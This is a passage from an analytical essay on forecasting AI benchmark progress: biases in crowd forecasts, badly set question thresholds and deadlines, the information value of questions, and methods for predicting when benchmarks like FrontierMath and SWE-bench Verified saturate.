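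The errors also fit the idea that forecasters think in percentage points. Six of the forecasts were made about a year ahead, when the score was below half of the scale: MATH and MMLU in 2022, and all of AI Digest's benchmarks except SWE-bench Verified. All six were too low, by 0.68 logits on average. Three other one-year forecasts about language models started above half, and their average error was −0.15 logits. This pattern was found after the fact in only nine results, so it justifies little more than testing the idea on new forecasts.

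On this evidence, forecasters more likely than not underpredict scores on new benchmarks by a modest amount. Prieto's larger set of questions, chosen without regard to how famous the benchmarks were, supports this too. But anyone who expects every forecast to be as wrong as the 2022 MATH forecast will overcorrect. Adding that forecast's error of 1.94 logits to AI Digest's FrontierMath forecast would have raised it from 40%, which was almost exactly right, to 82%.

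### Benchmark scores and dates for general AI

Forecasters can underpredict benchmark scores without predicting general AI too late. In one of Metaculus' most popular questions, they predict when someone will build a "weakly general" AI, which Alexander describes as a single system that can pass the SAT (an American university entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games and pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. The median predicted date moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, while FrontierMath scores rose steeply.

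The median can move later just because the event hasn't happened yet, even if forecasters haven't become more pessimistic. Suppose they had given a 20% chance that the event would happen during those eleven months. Once those months pass without it, the remaining 80% is rescaled to 100%, and the new median is the date that used to be the 60th percentile. The question is also still open, so we don't know whether either median was too early or too late.

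Forecasters can also agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean, as Epoch AI illustrates with Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Erdil expects human-level AI to take decades, largely because he thinks benchmark scores are a poor guide to how close it is. A score of 98% on a mathematics benchmark would do little to change his mind.

### What a fair test needs

People need to record their forecasts as numbers before the results are known, rather than rely on memories of having been surprised. Carlini's survey keeps each respondent's answers at a permanent link and offers yearly reminders until 2030, so people can't quietly revise what they believed.

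The test also needs a complete list of questions, fixed in advance and graded only after each deadline, that includes dull benchmarks and ones whose scores barely moved. If 75% of forecasts are really too low, the test would need about 30 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual significance level. The thirteen results above amount to at most six independent questions.

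Finally, the forecasts should be compared with a simple trend. A forecast can be too low because the forecaster ignored a visible trend or because something happened that no trend would have shown. Metaculus' forecast for MMLU in June 2023, for example, was too low but almost identical to the straight-line trend, so it isn't evidence that the crowd overlooked the trend. A crowd whose forecasts are regularly below both the trend and the result has ignored information it already had, a mistake it can correct.

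## How do questions get a threshold or deadline that is wrong from the start?

Even good forecasters can add little to a question that is practically settled by the time they answer it. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the benchmark *FrontierMath* on 8 November 2024, when AI systems solved fewer than 2% of its problems. Manifold soon had at least two markets on whether a system would score over 30% by the end of 2025. *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved "yes" on 31 January 2025, and *Will an AI score over 30% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025* did so on 20 February. Even if both opened on the day of the announcement, they lasted only 20% and 25% of the time until their deadline.

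Whether 30% looks far too low in hindsight depends on whose scores count. In Epoch AI's own tests, the best FrontierMath score was still 25% in the summer of 2025, so the two markets presumably accepted a higher figure from a developer. A market with the same threshold that counted only Epoch AI's tests would have stayed open for months longer.

The table adds five more questions that events overtook early. Two come from AI Digest's survey for 2025, which asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for cybersecurity and for model autonomy (a model's ability to improve itself or avoid being shut down) from Low to Medium. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that both had resolved "yes" by 8 May. The third is the "Above 10%" option in Manifold's *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025?* The last two come from research by the Forecasting Research Institute and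 have no threshold and deadline in the usual sense, so the table shows what forecasters expected instead.

| Question | Opened | Level at opening | Threshold | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold: FrontierMath, first market | 8 November 2024 or later | under 2% | 30% | end of 2025 | "yes" on 31 January 2025 |
| Manifold: FrontierMath, second market | 8 November 2024 or later | under 2% | 30% | end of 2025 | "yes" on 20 February 2025 |
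| AI Digest: cybersecurity rating | 30 November 2024 | Low | Medium | end of 2025 | "yes" by 8 May 2025 |
| AI Digest: model autonomy rating | 30 November 2024 | Low | Medium | end of 2025 | "yes" by 8 May 2025 |
| Manifold: Humanity's Last Exam | February 2025 or later | 8.9% | 10% | end of 2025 | 18.8% by a model from March 2025 |
| Biosecurity study: virology test | December 2024 | — | score of the best of five expert teams | most forecasts after 2030 | matched by April 2025 |
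| LEAP: LiveCodeBench Pro Hard | 20 November 2025 | about 7% | median forecast of 33% | end of 2030 | 33% within weeks of the survey's close |

An early "yes" doesn't prove that a question was set wrong. AI Digest's respondents gave the cybersecurity rating a 60% chance of rising and the autonomy rating a 65% chance, so neither outcome was close to certain when the survey opened.

Models don't always reach high thresholds quickly. The Metaculus question *Will a large language model (LLM) solve ≥ 40% of FrontierMath questions* (2025) opened on 15 March 2025 with a deadline two months away. Its 14 forecasters gave "yes" an 18% chance, and it resolved "no".

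### A virology test that AI passed years early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* is the most serious case in the table. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year. The institute also asked how the risk would change in each of 13 scenarios in which language models gained some new ability.

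The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% in a scenario where AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The median respondent in the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, didn't expect AI to match that team until after 2030.

The institute then worked with SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, to compare current models with the virologists. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 matched the best team, so it could answer troubleshooting questions as well as leading specialists. That doesn't mean o3 could guide a beginner through making a virus, which the study treated as a separate ability.

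The forecasts were badly wrong, but the respondents had little evidence to work from. People who forecast MATH or FrontierMath can start from the latest published score, while these respondents had to guess both how good AI already was and how fast it would improve. TIME reports that Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a co-author of the study, was testing AI systems for that ability at the time, and the forecasters didn't know. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, so a model that could pass may have existed while people were still filling in the survey.

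The risk estimates held up better than the dates. Experts had estimated the risk if tests in early 2026 showed that AI had this ability, and that condition was met ahead of time. But people may judge a danger differently once it stops being hypothetical. TIME reports that the institute planned to ask the same experts again to see whether their estimates had risen as they had predicted.

### Starting scores that are already out of date

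When AI Digest's survey opened on 30 November 2024, it listed the best scores as 2.0% on FrontierMath and 55% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI announced o3 three weeks later, and AI Digest changed the figures to 24% and 71.7%. Binksmith and colleagues note that o3 had already beaten the median end-of-2025 FrontierMath forecast from people who answered before the announcement.

The rise from 2% to the final result of 40.7% is 3.5 logits, and the jump from 2% to 24% accounts for 2.7 of them. More than three quarters of the progress that early respondents had to forecast therefore happened in the survey's first three weeks. (With o3's lower score in Epoch AI's own tests, the share is about 70%.)

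AI Digest later decided that one of the new figures, o3's 71.7%, didn't count because o3 had five attempts at each task and the question allowed only one. The best valid score at the end of December was 62%. This may help explain why the median forecast of 88% was too high. A respondent who started from 71.7% and forecast 88% expected a gain of about 1.1 logits. The same gain from 62% would have given about 82%, close to the actual 80.9%.

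The 24% for FrontierMath was partly guesswork. Under the survey's rules, an AI system's computing couldn't cost more than paying a person to do the same work. OpenAI had reported a score of about 25% for o3, but not what it cost to run. In the comments on a matching Manifold market, the organisers estimated what o3 and a graduate student would each cost per problem at scores of 8% and 25%, then worked out the score at which the two costs were equal. They got 16% at first, and 24% after revising the cost estimates.

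Question writers can also miss a published score. AI Digest gave 35% as the record on Cybench, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for o1. The median forecast was 62%, which was 1.1 logits above 35% but 20 points too low. The same gain in logits from 45% would have given 71%, so the old figure could account for nearly half of the shortfall.

Delay between drafting and launch has the same effect. If scores are rising by 4 logits a year, they rise by one logit during three months of reviewing and testing a question, enough to take a record from 10% to 23%, or from 50% to 73%. With the record at 10%, a threshold of 20% might look ambitious in the first draft, but scores would already have passed it by launch. Good Judgment Open kept this delay short. Its question about Humanity's Last Exam opened on 6 February 2026 and quoted the high score as of 2 February.

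Surveys that stay open for a long time go out of date even if their figures are right on the first day. AI Digest's survey, for example, stayed open for 51 days.

### Round numbers and borrowed deadlines

Question writers like round thresholds because they are easy to remember and discuss, but the next round number may be very close to the current score. Manifold's market on Humanity's Last Exam listed 8.93% as the highest score, so the "Above 10%" option required 1.07 points more, or about 27 of the benchmark's 2,500 questions. Scores on the exam rose by about two and a half points a month in 2025. At that pace, the gap would have closed in 13 days. Traders soon asked the moderators to resolve the market because Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 18.8%.

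One system may have passed 10% before the market opened. McKenna (2025) reported on a new OpenAI research agent on 12 February 2025, in *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam*. The market's list of top scores includes a Claude model from that month but leaves out deep research, perhaps because it is an agent and not just a language model. A question writer who excludes agents needs to say so, or traders will disagree about whether a system has already passed the threshold.

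A round-number threshold can also be closer than it seems. A FrontierMath threshold of 30% was 28 points above a score of 2%, but only about five points above the score announced for o3 six weeks after the benchmark's launch. Manifold's version of the AI Digest question had the same problem, because its highest answer range was 30–100%. By mid-January 2025, traders had put 89% of the probability in that range, so readers could learn almost nothing from the market about whether to expect 35% or 90%.

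Manifold made a new market with different ranges and said it would do the same whenever AI beat expectations. The first market's top range proved too broad, but staff had decided against offering 20 ranges because that would have spread traders' money too thinly for the prices to mean much. The numeric question on Metaculus, which opened on 4 December 2024, didn't need replacing after o3 because forecasters could move their distributions upwards.

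Question writers can set a wrong deadline by borrowing it from a subject that changes more slowly. In late 2025, LEAP's survey asked about the end of 2030 for both data-centre capacity and scores on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that large data centres had a total capacity of 36 gigawatts in 2024 and that the median expert expected 92 gigawatts by 2030. That date is sensible for data centres because companies need years to build that much capacity, but a new model can raise a benchmark score as soon as it is released.

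Using the same dates for every subject makes answers easier to compare, and a panel that studies long-term change has to ask about distant years. But LiveCodeBench Pro's problems change over time, and the question counts the best score on any set. Because one model scored 33% in the first few weeks, the question can't resolve any lower, even if every model scores only 20% on a harder set next year.

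### Results that only insiders know

Developers test their models before announcing them, so the best public score is often lower than the best score that exists. A participant in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT wrote in a comment on Steinhardt's 2023 review that they had skipped the MMLU questions because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

Readers of that review disagreed about whether people with inside knowledge should forecast. One wanted them to, because it would make the forecasts more accurate. Another replied that employees and early testers have promised to keep what they know secret, and that a forecast based on it breaks that promise.

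OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath was also secret at first. The contract barred Epoch AI from disclosing it without OpenAI's permission. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch AI asked for permission before the launch in November 2024 and received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. Many of the contributing mathematicians hadn't known about the funding either. Anyone who wrote a forecasting question in November therefore lacked a useful clue, since a company that commissions a benchmark presumably plans to test its own models on it.

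Question writers can check the latest leaderboards but not a laboratory's internal ones, so it would be unfair to blame them when a secret result passes their threshold. They can still expect the true record to be somewhat higher than the published one.

### Thresholds that no system can reach

A threshold can also be too high. If faulty tests cap scores on SWE-bench Verified at about 84%, a question about reaching 90% would never properly resolve "yes", however good AI became at programming. Forecasters who understood this would give low probabilities, which readers might mistake for doubts about AI's programming ability.

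An unreachable threshold is much harder to notice than one that is too low. When a question resolves "yes" after a few weeks, the mistake is obvious. A question with an unreachable threshold stays open until its deadline and then resolves "no", as a good question might. For example, the "no" on the Metaculus question about 85% on FrontierMath does not show that the threshold may have been above the ceiling. Such questions are therefore probably more common than the known examples suggest.

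Correcting a benchmark can turn a threshold that was impossible to reach into one that is too easy. If the Metaculus question had run for another year, its 85% threshold might have been impossible on the original problems and easy on the corrected ones, where the best score reached 94%.

A question can also become impossible to answer if the measure it relies on is replaced before the deadline. AI Digest asked about four of OpenAI's risk ratings, and in April 2025 OpenAI replaced the system behind them. The new system doesn't cover persuasion, so the persuasion question, which the median respondent had given a 40% chance, never resolved. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to go unanswered too. But according to Epoch AI, it resolved "yes", apparently because GPT-5.2 was strong enough to meet the old definition of High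 risk.

Something similar can happen when developers stop reporting a benchmark, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. A question that runs to the end of the year may then resolve on an old record, even if newer models could beat it.

### What a mis-set question costs

In information theory, an outcome with probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits of information, so unlikely outcomes carry more. Before a yes/no question resolves, the average it can be expected to provide is its entropy:

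H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of "yes". At 95%, the first part is about 0.07 and the second about 0.22, which gives 0.29 bits.

| Probability of "yes" | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 65% | 0.93 |
| 89% | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |

A question with a forecast of 50% provides one bit of information on average, about as much as twelve separate questions at 99%. AI Digest's question about model autonomy began at 65%, where the average is nearly a full bit, although it resolved early. In January 2025, Manifold's traders put a question about passing 30% on FrontierMath at 89%, where the average is half a bit.

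The formula's result is misleading if the probability is wrong, and forecasters may be confident for bad reasons. Suppose a respondent in the biosecurity study had given a 5% chance that AI would match the best team of virologists by mid-2025. By that estimate, a question about it would have been expected to provide only 0.29 bits. The surprising "yes" would then have provided 4.3 bits. Before discarding a question as too easy or too hard, its writer should check that the confidence is based on solid evidence, such as a published score.

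Easy questions also distort track records. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives 99% to the correct answer on every near-certain question averages −0.01 per question. Someone who takes on harder questions, says 70% each time and is perfectly calibrated averages about −0.61. The first forecaster scores far better but may be no more skilled. Comparing people only on questions they both answered removes this advantage.

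Near-duplicate questions can also inflate a trader's record. A trader who bet "yes" in both FrontierMath markets got two correct predictions from what was probably one development. On a platform with many low thresholds, people could build a good record just by betting "yes" on every question about a benchmark.

Long-range panels are hurt most, because they can't easily replace a question that people have already answered. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to identify the LEAP members who were most accurate on questions such as LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, then see what they believe about other subjects. But GPT-5.2 has already reached the median expert's forecast for 2030. A quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60%, so the question can still distinguish between some of the higher forecasts. If the score is close to 100% by 2030, though, the people who gave the highest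 numbers will rank as the most accurate, whether or not they had good reasons.

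## How well can the date of saturation be predicted?

A question writer who knew roughly when a benchmark would saturate could avoid most mis-set questions. People have tried to predict the date with methods ranging from a line through two past scores to statistical models of hundreds of AI systems. Some forecasts came within a few points or a couple of months of what happened, while others would have missed by years. The complicated methods haven't clearly beaten the simple ones.

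### A straight line in logits

For the simplest method, a forecaster needs only two past frontier scores and their dates. Steady progress is a straight line on the logit scale, so

months to go = (logit of threshold − logit of current score) / logits gained per month

Extrapolating from past gains worked badly on MATH. The best score rose from 6.9% in August 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, a gain of 2.6 logits in about ten months. Another gain of that size over the next ten months would have raised it to about 93% by the end of April 2023. At the end of June 2023 the best score was 69.6%, a gain of only 0.8 logits in a year.

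The line was too steep because one model, Minerva, produced the whole gain, and the ten months ran from the start of Hypermind's contest to Minerva's announcement. Other start and end dates give very different predictions of when a score would pass 90%.

| Scores used | Logits a month | Predicted date for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 and June 2022 | 0.26 | March 2023 |
| March 2021 and June 2022 | 0.17 | August 2023 |
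| June 2022 and June 2023 | 0.07 | March 2025 |
| March 2021 and June 2023 | 0.12 | June 2024 |

OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% in September 2024, so the actual saturation date was no later than that. The prediction based on the longest stretch of data came closest, probably because it averages the sudden jump with the slower periods before and after it.

On a four-option test, a forecaster should correct each score p for guessing, as (p − 0.25)/0.75, before extrapolating. In Epoch AI's runs, the best score on GPQA Diamond rose from 42% to 54% in the seven months to June 2024. The corrected scores are 23% and 39%, and a straight line through their logits reaches the equivalent of an uncorrected 90% in spring 2026. Without the correction, the line reaches 90% only at the end of 2026. The best score actually passed 90% in the second half of 2025, so the correction removed about half of the error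 or more. However, a straight line through the percentages would also have given spring 2026, so logits had no advantage here.

The correction mattered less on MMLU, where the record in summer 2022 was 67.5% and rising by about 1.2 points a month. Extending that trend for a year in logits gives 79% without the correction and 81% with it. The actual result was 86.4%, so the method's forecast was somewhat too low, although its forecast for another benchmark in the same year was far too high.

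Extrapolation's best result is on FrontierMath Tier 4. The best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 31.3% in December, and extrapolating from those scores gives a date of July 2026 for passing 90%. The actual best score was roughly 88% in June and 97.6% in September. But Epoch AI had corrected the benchmark in the meantime. On the original problems, a perfect system might have scored only a little over 60%, in which case the score would never have reached 90%.

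More flexible curves can estimate the ceiling from the data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* fits a straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve (an S-curve that flattens more slowly than it rises) to the best scores on 14 benchmarks. It then chooses among them with a statistic that favours a close fit and few parameters. Both S-curves have four parameters, so they need a long run of scores. For example, scores of 5%, 10% and 18% at six-month intervals lie close to both a logistic curve that levels off at 100% and one that levels off at 60%.

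A good fit to past scores doesn't show which curve is right. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted several curves to METR's time horizons, and an S-curve had by far the smallest error. But the data covered few AI models, and the paper measured the error on the same data it used for fitting. It also concedes that forecasts beyond the data can't generally be validated.

### How much earlier benchmarks gained in their first year

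A new benchmark has only one frontier score, so a forecaster has no trend to extrapolate. The forecaster can instead assume that the benchmark will behave like a typical member of a reference class, which is a list of similar past cases. The table lists six benchmarks whose first-year scores are known at least roughly.

| Benchmark | First score | About a year later | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
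| MATH | 6.9% | about 7% | about 0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42% | 62% (after 10 months) | 1.2, adjusted for guessing |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.0% | 38.3% | 2.0 |
| LAMBADA | 7.3% | 49% | 2.5 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | under 2% | 40.7% (after 13 months) | at least 3.5 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% | about 88% (after 11 months, on corrected problems) | 4.9 |

A fair test of the method uses only benchmarks that had completed their first year by the time of the forecast. When FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and Tier 4 came out, those were MATH, GPQA Diamond and LAMBADA, whose median first-year gain was 1.2 logits. That gain would have given forecasts of about 6% for FrontierMath, 22% for Humanity's Last Exam and 15% for Tier 4. All three were too low, Tier 4's by more than 70 points. Even LAMBADA's gain, the largest of the three, would have given forecasts that were too low for both parts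 of FrontierMath.

Progress has sped up, so forecasts based on older cases will tend to be too slow. Including newer cases makes the range very wide. FrontierMath Erdős started at 3%. The median gain in the table would take it to about 23% after a year, but the full range runs from 3% to about 80%. This range is still useful, because a forecaster would need a good reason to give a narrower 90% interval.

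The six benchmarks are also famous, and benchmarks whose scores rise quickly may be more likely to become famous. In Ott and colleagues' much larger collection, about a third of the score histories rose early and then barely changed. Forecasts based on benchmarks drawn from that collection would have been lower, and even further off for these three benchmarks.

There is little evidence that narrowing the class to benchmarks with the same language or question format would help predict saturation. Akhtar and colleagues tested several hypotheses, including that public, English-only and multiple-choice benchmarks saturate sooner, and found no factor among them with as consistent a link to saturation as age and test size.

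### Computing power and other benchmarks as predictors

Companies plan their training runs in advance, so it would help to know what score a given amount of computing power will produce. A scaling law is a formula for this kind of relationship. It usually measures training compute in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen studied how well such formulas predict benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues summarise his answer as "moderately".

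*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines about 7,000 versions of models on six benchmarks. Models trained with the same computing power can score very differently, depending on how developers refine them afterwards. The paper therefore estimates an S-curve that 98% of models with a given amount of computing power should fall below. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve is at 54% on the hardest MATH problems and 42% on GPQA.

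They fitted each boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next period, which was usually three months long. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. But only 2% of models are supposed to score above the boundary, so an error of two points can mean that twice as many do. A flat line that ignored computing power was off by 3.6 points on average, against 2.2 for the S-curve.

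Zhang and colleagues also tested only models within the range of computing power they had already fitted. Their results show that the relationship between computing power and score can be stable from one quarter to the next, but they don't show that it predicts what a much larger model will score a year later. On the hardest MATH problems the relationship wasn't stable, because newer models kept scoring higher with the same computing power.

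Another approach is to predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used the scores of 77 openly available models on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, compressed these scores into three numbers per model, the first of which roughly measured general ability and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The paper then fitted an S-curve relating the three numbers to the score on a new task, using only weak models, and used the curve to predict the scores of strong ones.

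They tried this on tasks that other researchers had called "emergent", meaning that models seem to go suddenly from failure to success. Using results from 47 weaker models, they could often predict where 30 stronger models would start to succeed, and their predictions were much better than those based on computing power alone. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 new models. The predictions held up on the tasks they highlight, including for Llama 3.1 405B, one of the most capable open models of the time.

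There is less evidence for the paper's best-known claim, that it precisely predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, which takes many steps to complete a task instead of answering once. One of the two agent benchmarks had GPT-4 and Claude 2 in its test set, and the other had only GPT-4. Three accurate predictions are encouraging but could be partly luck.

The method needs only 10 to 20 models for a useful fit, but it can't predict a date on its own because it also needs the future model's scores on other tests.

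#### A forecast for SWE-bench Verified

In 2025, researchers predicted a model's general ability from its release date, then used that ability to predict its benchmark score. This method did best of the six they compared on the past scores of 38 models. A version that measured general ability by people's votes between chatbots' answers did nearly as well.

They then tested 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and forecast that in early 2026, models with simple agent software would solve 55% of the tasks and models with carefully tuned software would solve 85%.

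The best reported score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the higher forecast was four points too high. That forecast was slightly above the benchmark's probable ceiling of 84%, which the researchers couldn't have known. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on the leaderboard that gives every model the same agent software. If that software is comparable to what the researchers used, their lower forecast was 22 points too low. They expected tuning to add 30 points, but it added about four, though the ceiling left little room for a larger difference.

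### One ability scale for all benchmarks

Forecasters can use the Epoch Capabilities Index to make a similar two-step forecast for any benchmark it includes. They first extend the trend in the index to predict its future value, C. They then put C into the benchmark's S-curve, σ(α(C − D)), where D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the curve's slope.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast on Planned Obsolescence that the highest index score would be 169 at the end of the year. The highest score was then 154 and had been growing by 15.5 points a year. She worked out that 169 corresponds to about 85% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, though she expected about 80% because she thought progress would slow near the top.

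Her numbers are enough for a rough version of the curve, assuming that an index score of 154 corresponds to 40.7%, the best FrontierMath score at the time. Going from 40.7% to 85% takes 2.1 logits over 15 index points, so α is 0.14 and D, the index score at which the benchmark score should pass 50%, is about 157.

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had brought the index to 166, close to the forecast and about two points above a straight line from 154 to Cotra's 169. The curve converts 166 into a FrontierMath score of 79%, which is 15 points below the best score Todd reports for that month, 94%.

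The corrections to FrontierMath may explain most of that gap. Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems after Cotra made her forecast. If every one of those problems had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a score of 40.7% on the old version would correspond to about 70% of the sound problems. A curve with the same slope that starts from 70% at 154 reaches 93% at 166. Some errors were probably harmless, so this is the extreme case, but a smaller share of damaging errors would still explain much of the gap.

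Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists the old and corrected versions separately, which should prevent this mistake. It also shows how much data the method needs, since the current index draws on 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Anyone who uses the published index can skip most of the data collection, but a new benchmark still needs scores from several models before it has a usable curve.

Ho and colleagues tested the first step by extending the trend as if it were September 2024. Their forecast for the following year was slightly too low, which is a fairly good result because they had deliberately chosen the hardest starting point, just before reasoning models appeared. They are more cautious about the second step. They suggest that extending a benchmark's own scores may be better when the benchmark depends on skills that don't follow general ability closely.

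### When will AI match superforecasters?

A forecaster can also project when AI will reach a human baseline. The best-documented example is a projection for ForecastBench, which scores probability forecasts of real events. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger made this projection for the Forecasting Research Institute in autumn 2025.

At the time, ForecastBench used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The benchmark also adjusts for how hard each question is. Superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the remaining gap of 0.020 equalled about 15 months of progress.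 The fitted trend reached the superforecasters' score in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

Separate projections for the benchmark's two types of question gave earlier dates, June 2026 for questions generated from databases and March 2026 for questions from prediction markets. The overall date is probably later than both because different models led on each type, while the overall score averages the two, so the overall record depends on a single model that does well on both.

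GPT-4.5 led on the market questions mainly by copying the market's own forecast, which was included in its instructions. The correlation between its answers and that forecast was 0.994. Bastani and colleagues found this themselves and also published results for models that aren't given the market forecast.

The statistical tie that the institute announced in mid-2026 fits the projection, because a tie should come before the crossing. If the standard error of the gap is 0.006, the gap stops being statistically significant once it falls below about 0.012. If the gap closes by 0.016 a year, that happens nine months before it reaches zero. The tie therefore doesn't show that the models crossed early, and the November date could still be right or wrong.

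Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in the comparison answered in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update. Superforecasters normally work in teams, and the Good Judgment Project found that teams beat individuals. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters also never answered the same questions, so the benchmark compares them indirectly, through other models.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the outcome, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus' results and about 80 outside sources, finds that AI systems forecast better than the public but still worse than the best human forecasters.

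The objection affects what a crossing would mean more than when it will happen. It is easier to predict when models will reach a baseline fixed in 2024 than when they will overtake people who keep improving, perhaps with AI's help. The institute has promised a new round with superforecasters in the autumn, and a stronger human score would push the date back. If models improve by 0.016 a year, each 0.004 improvement in the superforecasters' score adds three months.

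The choice of scale can also change the predicted date. Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench now uses an index from 0% to 100% on which an uninformed guess scores 50%. On the Brier scale, the same guess is a quarter of the way from perfect to worst. A trend that is straight on one scale is therefore curved on the other, so extending a straight line on each gives somewhat different dates.

### How large are the errors?

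The table compares the forecasts whose results are known. As before, a plus sign means that the forecast was too low.

| Method | Target | Forecast | Result | Error in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit line | MATH, spring 2023 | 93% | 69.6% (June) | −1.8 |
| Logit line | MMLU, June 2023 | 81% | 86.4% | +0.4 |
| Reference class | Humanity's Last Exam, after a year | 22% | 38.3% | +0.8 |
| Reference class | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, after a year | 6% | 40.7% | +2.3 |
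| Reference class | FrontierMath Tier 4, after a year | 15% | about 88% | +3.7 |
| Release date and general ability | SWE-bench Verified, tuned software | 85% | 80.9% | −0.3 |
| Release date and general ability | SWE-bench Verified, simple software | 55% | 76.8% | +1.0 |
| Capabilities index | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, at an index of 166 | 79% | 94% | +1.4 |

We can't rank the methods by these numbers, because the targets differ and some were much harder than others. The logit lines and the reference classes were also reconstructed later, and nobody published them at the time. The index forecast had the further advantage of using the real index value.

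The thirteen group forecasts that had reached their deadlines had an average absolute error of about 0.6 logits, and only two of the eight errors above are smaller. When both forecast the same target, the groups did much better than the trend line on MATH in 2023 and slightly better on MMLU. On SWE-bench Verified, the statistical forecast of 85% was closer to the result than the 88% from AI Digest's survey. People can use trends too, so the groups' success partly reflects these methods combined with some judgement. In the XPT, however, a simple trend rule did at least as well as the groups' medians across all subjects.

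A forecaster who overestimates the rate of progress can predict saturation too early by at most the time it actually takes, but one who underestimates the rate can predict it too late by any amount. Tier 4 took 14 months to saturate. At the 1.2 logits a year that the reference class suggested, it would have taken more than four years just to pass 90%.

### Where every method breaks down

All these methods assume that future models will improve much as past ones did, so a new technique can make any of their forecasts wrong. Cotra recorded her forecasts for 2025 about a week before o3's jump on FrontierMath, which no trend available at the time would have predicted. Zhang and colleagues note that if too many later models scored above their boundary, that would be a sign of a new training method. The forecaster can then refit the curve, but the first forecast will already have been wrong.

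Benchmarks that almost no model can solve are hard to forecast for a different reason. A model that answers one question out of 50 correctly scores 2%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 0.05% to 11%. That range spans 5.5 logits, or 16 months of progress at 4 logits a year. If the model gets no answers right, the logit of its score is minus infinity, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-2 and its predecessor would both have scored 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. They cite Owen for the related finding that forecasting is especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the S-curve. Their own method probably makes new benchmarks look too difficult, which would make the predicted date of saturation too late.

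When scores are near a benchmark's ceiling, a small error in the estimated ceiling causes a large error in the logit score. If the ceiling is 96%, a system that scores 90% has earned 94% of the available points, or 2.7 logits. If the ceiling is 92%, the same system has earned 98%, or 3.8 logits. At 4 logits a year, that 1.1-logit difference is more than three months of progress.

Once top models all score near the ceiling, their scores also no longer show how fast ability is growing. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) looks for that information in transcripts of models solving the problems. Even when models get the same items right, differences in how they solve them can help predict which will do better on harder tasks. But the paper warns that these predictions can fail when new models bring "paradigm shifts".

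## How should a question writer set the threshold and the deadline?

A question writer needs a threshold that AI might or might not reach by the deadline. A rough projection is good enough to find one, even though the methods for predicting saturation are too inaccurate to give a reliable date.

A hypothetical benchmark has 400 tasks, and the top score on it has risen from 15% to 30% in the past six months. A question writer wants to ask whether any system will reach 70% and has to choose a deadline.

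### Projecting the score

On the logit scale, 15% is −1.73 and 30% is −0.85. The score has gained nearly 0.9 logits in six months, or about 1.8 a year. Another year at that pace would bring the score to about 72%. Progress could easily be slower or faster, so the writer also tries half the pace, which gives 51%, and double the pace, which gives 94%.

The score would reach 70% in about 11 months at the recent pace, 23 months at half that pace and 6 months at double. A one-year deadline is near the middle of that range, so well-informed forecasters could disagree. With a three-year deadline, the question would resolve "no" only if progress slowed to less than a third of its recent pace.

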